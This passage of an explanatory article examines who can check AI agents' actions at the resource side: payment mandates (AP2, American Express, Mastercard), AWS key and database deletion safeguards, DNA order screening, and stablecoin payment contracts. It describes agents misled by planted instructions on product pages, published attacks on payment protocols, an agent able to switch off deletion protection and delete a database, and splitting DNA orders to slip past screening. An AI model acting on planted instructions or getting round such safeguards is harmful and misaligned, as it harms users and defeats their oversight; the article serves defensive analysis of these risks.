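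The check also does not have to be independent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the company that supplies the shopping agent to act as the credential provider too. That company would then control both the agent and the main check on the money, which would make the arrangement closer to a runtime gate than to a gate at the bank.

The bank that issued the card may not see the mandate. AP2 lets the merchant's side add a signal that an agent took part, but doesn't require it. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has drafted a framework to give all three access to this information.

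American Express published a framework in October 2026 in which the customer approves instructions, such as a merchant and a maximum budget, that set the scope of the card credential the agent uses at checkout. As The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains, the issuer receives the instructions before the agent buys anything, so it can check the purchase against them. The framework had no live integrations at launch, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

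### What the signature doesn't show

A valid signature shows that a key holder approved a particular text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text matches what the user wanted. The agent writes the first draft of each mandate, and it may have misunderstood the request or read a product page with planted instructions. If the manager approves a mandate for the wrong product without noticing, every later check will succeed.

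AP2 lets a verifier accept a signature from an agent provider it trusts instead of one from the user, and the open mandate in the specification's worked example carries a provider's key. The verifier then relies on the provider to have shown the user the right text and obtained their real approval.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed version 0.2 and reached the same general conclusion, that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. They listed 48 threats, rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so the attacks show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

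Some wishes are also hard to write as constraints. One example in AP2's documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A verifier can easily check the price, but somebody has to decide which seats count as close. If the merchant is unsure what the user wants, AP2 lets it require the user to come back and confirm.

American Express has the same problem when it decides which mistakes to pay for. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that if a customer asked for green shoes and a registered agent bought non-refundable red ones, the company would cover the cost. But under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, it may reject claims where the customer's intent was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. The company can compare a colour with an instruction, but it can't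 verify that a product is the best.

### Delayed deletion and screened orders

Cloud providers have gates that predate agents. In AWS's key management service, a customer can't delete an encryption key immediately, but must schedule the deletion and can cancel it during a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. Data encrypted with a deleted key is lost for good, so the delay gives the customer time to undo a mistake. It applies whether the call came from an MCP tool, a script or Cloudflare-style code execution. Applications can't use the key during the waiting period, which may cause an outage but also alerts people to the mistake.

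AWS owns this gate. It knows which account made the request and which key the request names, but not why anyone wants to delete the key. It imposes the delay for a commercial reason, because companies would be reluctant to store valuable data with a provider where one wrong call could destroy it.

AWS also offers a weaker safeguard for databases, called deletion protection, which prevents anyone from deleting a database while the setting is on. An agent with permission to change the setting can turn it off and then delete the database. The setting also doesn't stop a SQL statement from deleting every customer record. The customer has to withhold permission to change the setting and to delete records, or keep backups that the agent can't reach.

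Companies that make DNA to order have a different kind of gate. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare ordered sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. An agent's order would go through the same screening whether the agent placed it through a website, an email or a laboratory tool. The company has the sequence itself, which is much better evidence of what the product could do than a tool's description, but it may not know what the customer plans to do with the product.

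Suppliers screen orders partly because US rules restrict who may receive genetic material that could produce certain listed viruses, and partly because no supplier wants to be connected to an attack. However, a customer can split an order among several companies so that each receives only a harmless-looking fragment, and not every supplier belongs to the consortium. A laboratory with its own benchtop synthesiser doesn't need a supplier, so the check has to be in the machine, and only the manufacturer can put it there.

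### Resources without a gatekeeper

Some resources have no outside owner to run a gate. If an agent deletes the files on a user's laptop, no bank or cloud provider receives a request it could refuse. The operating system controls access, but it normally lets a program do whatever the user who started it could do. The practical safeguard is a sandbox, which is a runtime gate.

Cryptocurrency in a wallet that the user controls is a more serious case, because whoever has the wallet's key can spend what is in it. An agent with the key can send the whole balance to anyone, and the network checks little more than whether the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient.

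Even if the agent receives signed permission for only one payment, the blockchain may not enforce everything the user agreed to. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied payments in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. A card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry before money moves, but with a stablecoin only the token's contract, a program on the blockchain, can do so. The contract checks only the fields that the wallet signed.

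The team attacked 12 payment arrangements on local copies of the deployed code, with 300 simulated payments for each attack. Each attack either succeeded every time or failed every time. The table shows results for three arrangements. x402 is a Coinbase protocol that lets agents pay for things on the web, and Mandatelock is the team's own contract.

| Attack | Unlimited allowance | Standard x402 payment | Mandatelock |
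|---|---|---|---|
| Send the money to someone else | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Take more than the agreed amount | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Take the money after the deadline | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Submit the payment without being the chosen party | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Count the payment towards another order at the same price | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

An unlimited allowance, which lets another party draw on the wallet whenever it likes, is by far the most dangerous of the three. A standard x402 payment has milder weaknesses. The team also sampled 26,653 payments made between May and November 2026 and found that, for 98.7% of them, anyone who obtained the signature could have submitted the payment. That person could have delayed the payment or confused the merchant about which order it was for, but couldn't have stolen the money. The team didn't observe anyone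 doing this, and the median payment was about half a cent.

Mandatelock shows that a gate doesn't need a company to run it, because a smart contract can reject any payment that doesn't match the mandate. The contract rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in a test, and it cost about $0.00018 more per payment than a comparable transfer. But this stronger check made the user's prompt less informative, because the tested version of the MetaMask wallet displayed the contract's address instead of the merchant's. Like AP2, the contract can't determine whether the mandate reflects what the user wanted. It also gives no protection if the agent has the wallet's key and can pay without going through the contract.

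### Whether resources grow more slowly than tools

Resource-side gates keep up more easily if tools multiply faster than the resources they act on. The studies of MCP described earlier don't measure this, because they count servers, tools and types of operation, not the accounts, databases and machines behind them. Most tools on official servers were bare wrappers around existing interfaces, which is some indirect evidence that new tools often act on existing resources. But this doesn't show how fast new services appear, and coding agents that make it easy to write a tool also make it easy to launch a service.

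Even with slower growth, a single team of fixed size would eventually fall behind any steady doubling if it had to configure every gate. But a new resource usually comes with an owner, who can configure the gate for that resource alone. Many new resources also have an existing owner. If a company creates a hundred databases in a year, all at AWS, they all come with the same controls.

These gates are weakest when a new resource's owner has no reason to check anything. A bank has to identify a customer before opening an account, but an agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds. A start-up offering a payment service may also skip checks that an established bank would make.

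### Who pays for the check

When the gate is in the host, the company that runs the agent pays for it. The company has to classify tools and write rules, and its staff must handle the prompts. A bank can build one gate and divide the cost among all its customers, which helps small businesses and people at home who could never review a hundred tools. But customers without agents also pay part of that cost. When the bank wrongly refuses a payment, the customer loses time and the merchant may lose a sale, so the bank doesn't bear all the losses from being too strict.

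Owners who have to pay for mistakes have the strongest reason to check. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* cites payments lawyer Judie Rinearson as saying that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Someone who pays with a stablecoin may not have that protection. American Express has promised to go further and cover errors by registered agents in the future, but customers would first have to try to return the product. AP2 leaves disputes for others to resolve, but its mandates and receipts provide evidence of what each party approved, which may help settle who pays.

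### Letting owners recognise agents

A bank that can't tell an agent from its user has to apply the same rules to both. If it could tell them apart, it might let the user pay a new supplier immediately but hold an agent's first payment to that supplier for a day. A cloud provider could let an agent create databases but allow only a person to delete them.

Some payment systems already identify agents. With Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, a business gives each agent a credential and sets what it may buy and how much it may spend. These limits are enforced at the point of payment. Merchants can identify the business behind the agent, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. In a completed pilot in Singapore, an agent used the system to buy digital services.

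Other proposals would work beyond payments. One draft at the IETF, the organisation that develops many of the internet's technical standards, would give agents identities and a signed record of who delegated what to whom. Another, IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), would address the problem that the owner doesn't know the wider task. The agent would describe a "mission" in ordinary language, and a server acting for the user would pass the mission and its history to whoever decides about each request. A bank's payment rule could then take account of the purchase order behind the payment. But the agent writes the description, so a manipulated agent might describe its mission falsely. Sharing the whole task also reveals more about the user, whereas AP2 deliberately shows each company only the limits it needs to check. Both proposals are early drafts that may change or lapse.

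Identifiers work only if agents use them. An agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user, and the US standards agency NIST has noticed people sharing too many of their credentials with agents. Stricter rules for agents would give users another reason to let their agents pass as human. Service owners can counter this by offering benefits to agents that identify themselves. American Express, for example, plans to cover errors only for registered agents that send it the customer's instructions. Owners can also require proof that a person is present, such as a fingerprint, before the most dangerous actions.

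Even a perfect identifier shows only which agent made a request and who is responsible for it. An agent that follows planted instructions still has a valid credential, so the bank still needs the same payment limits.
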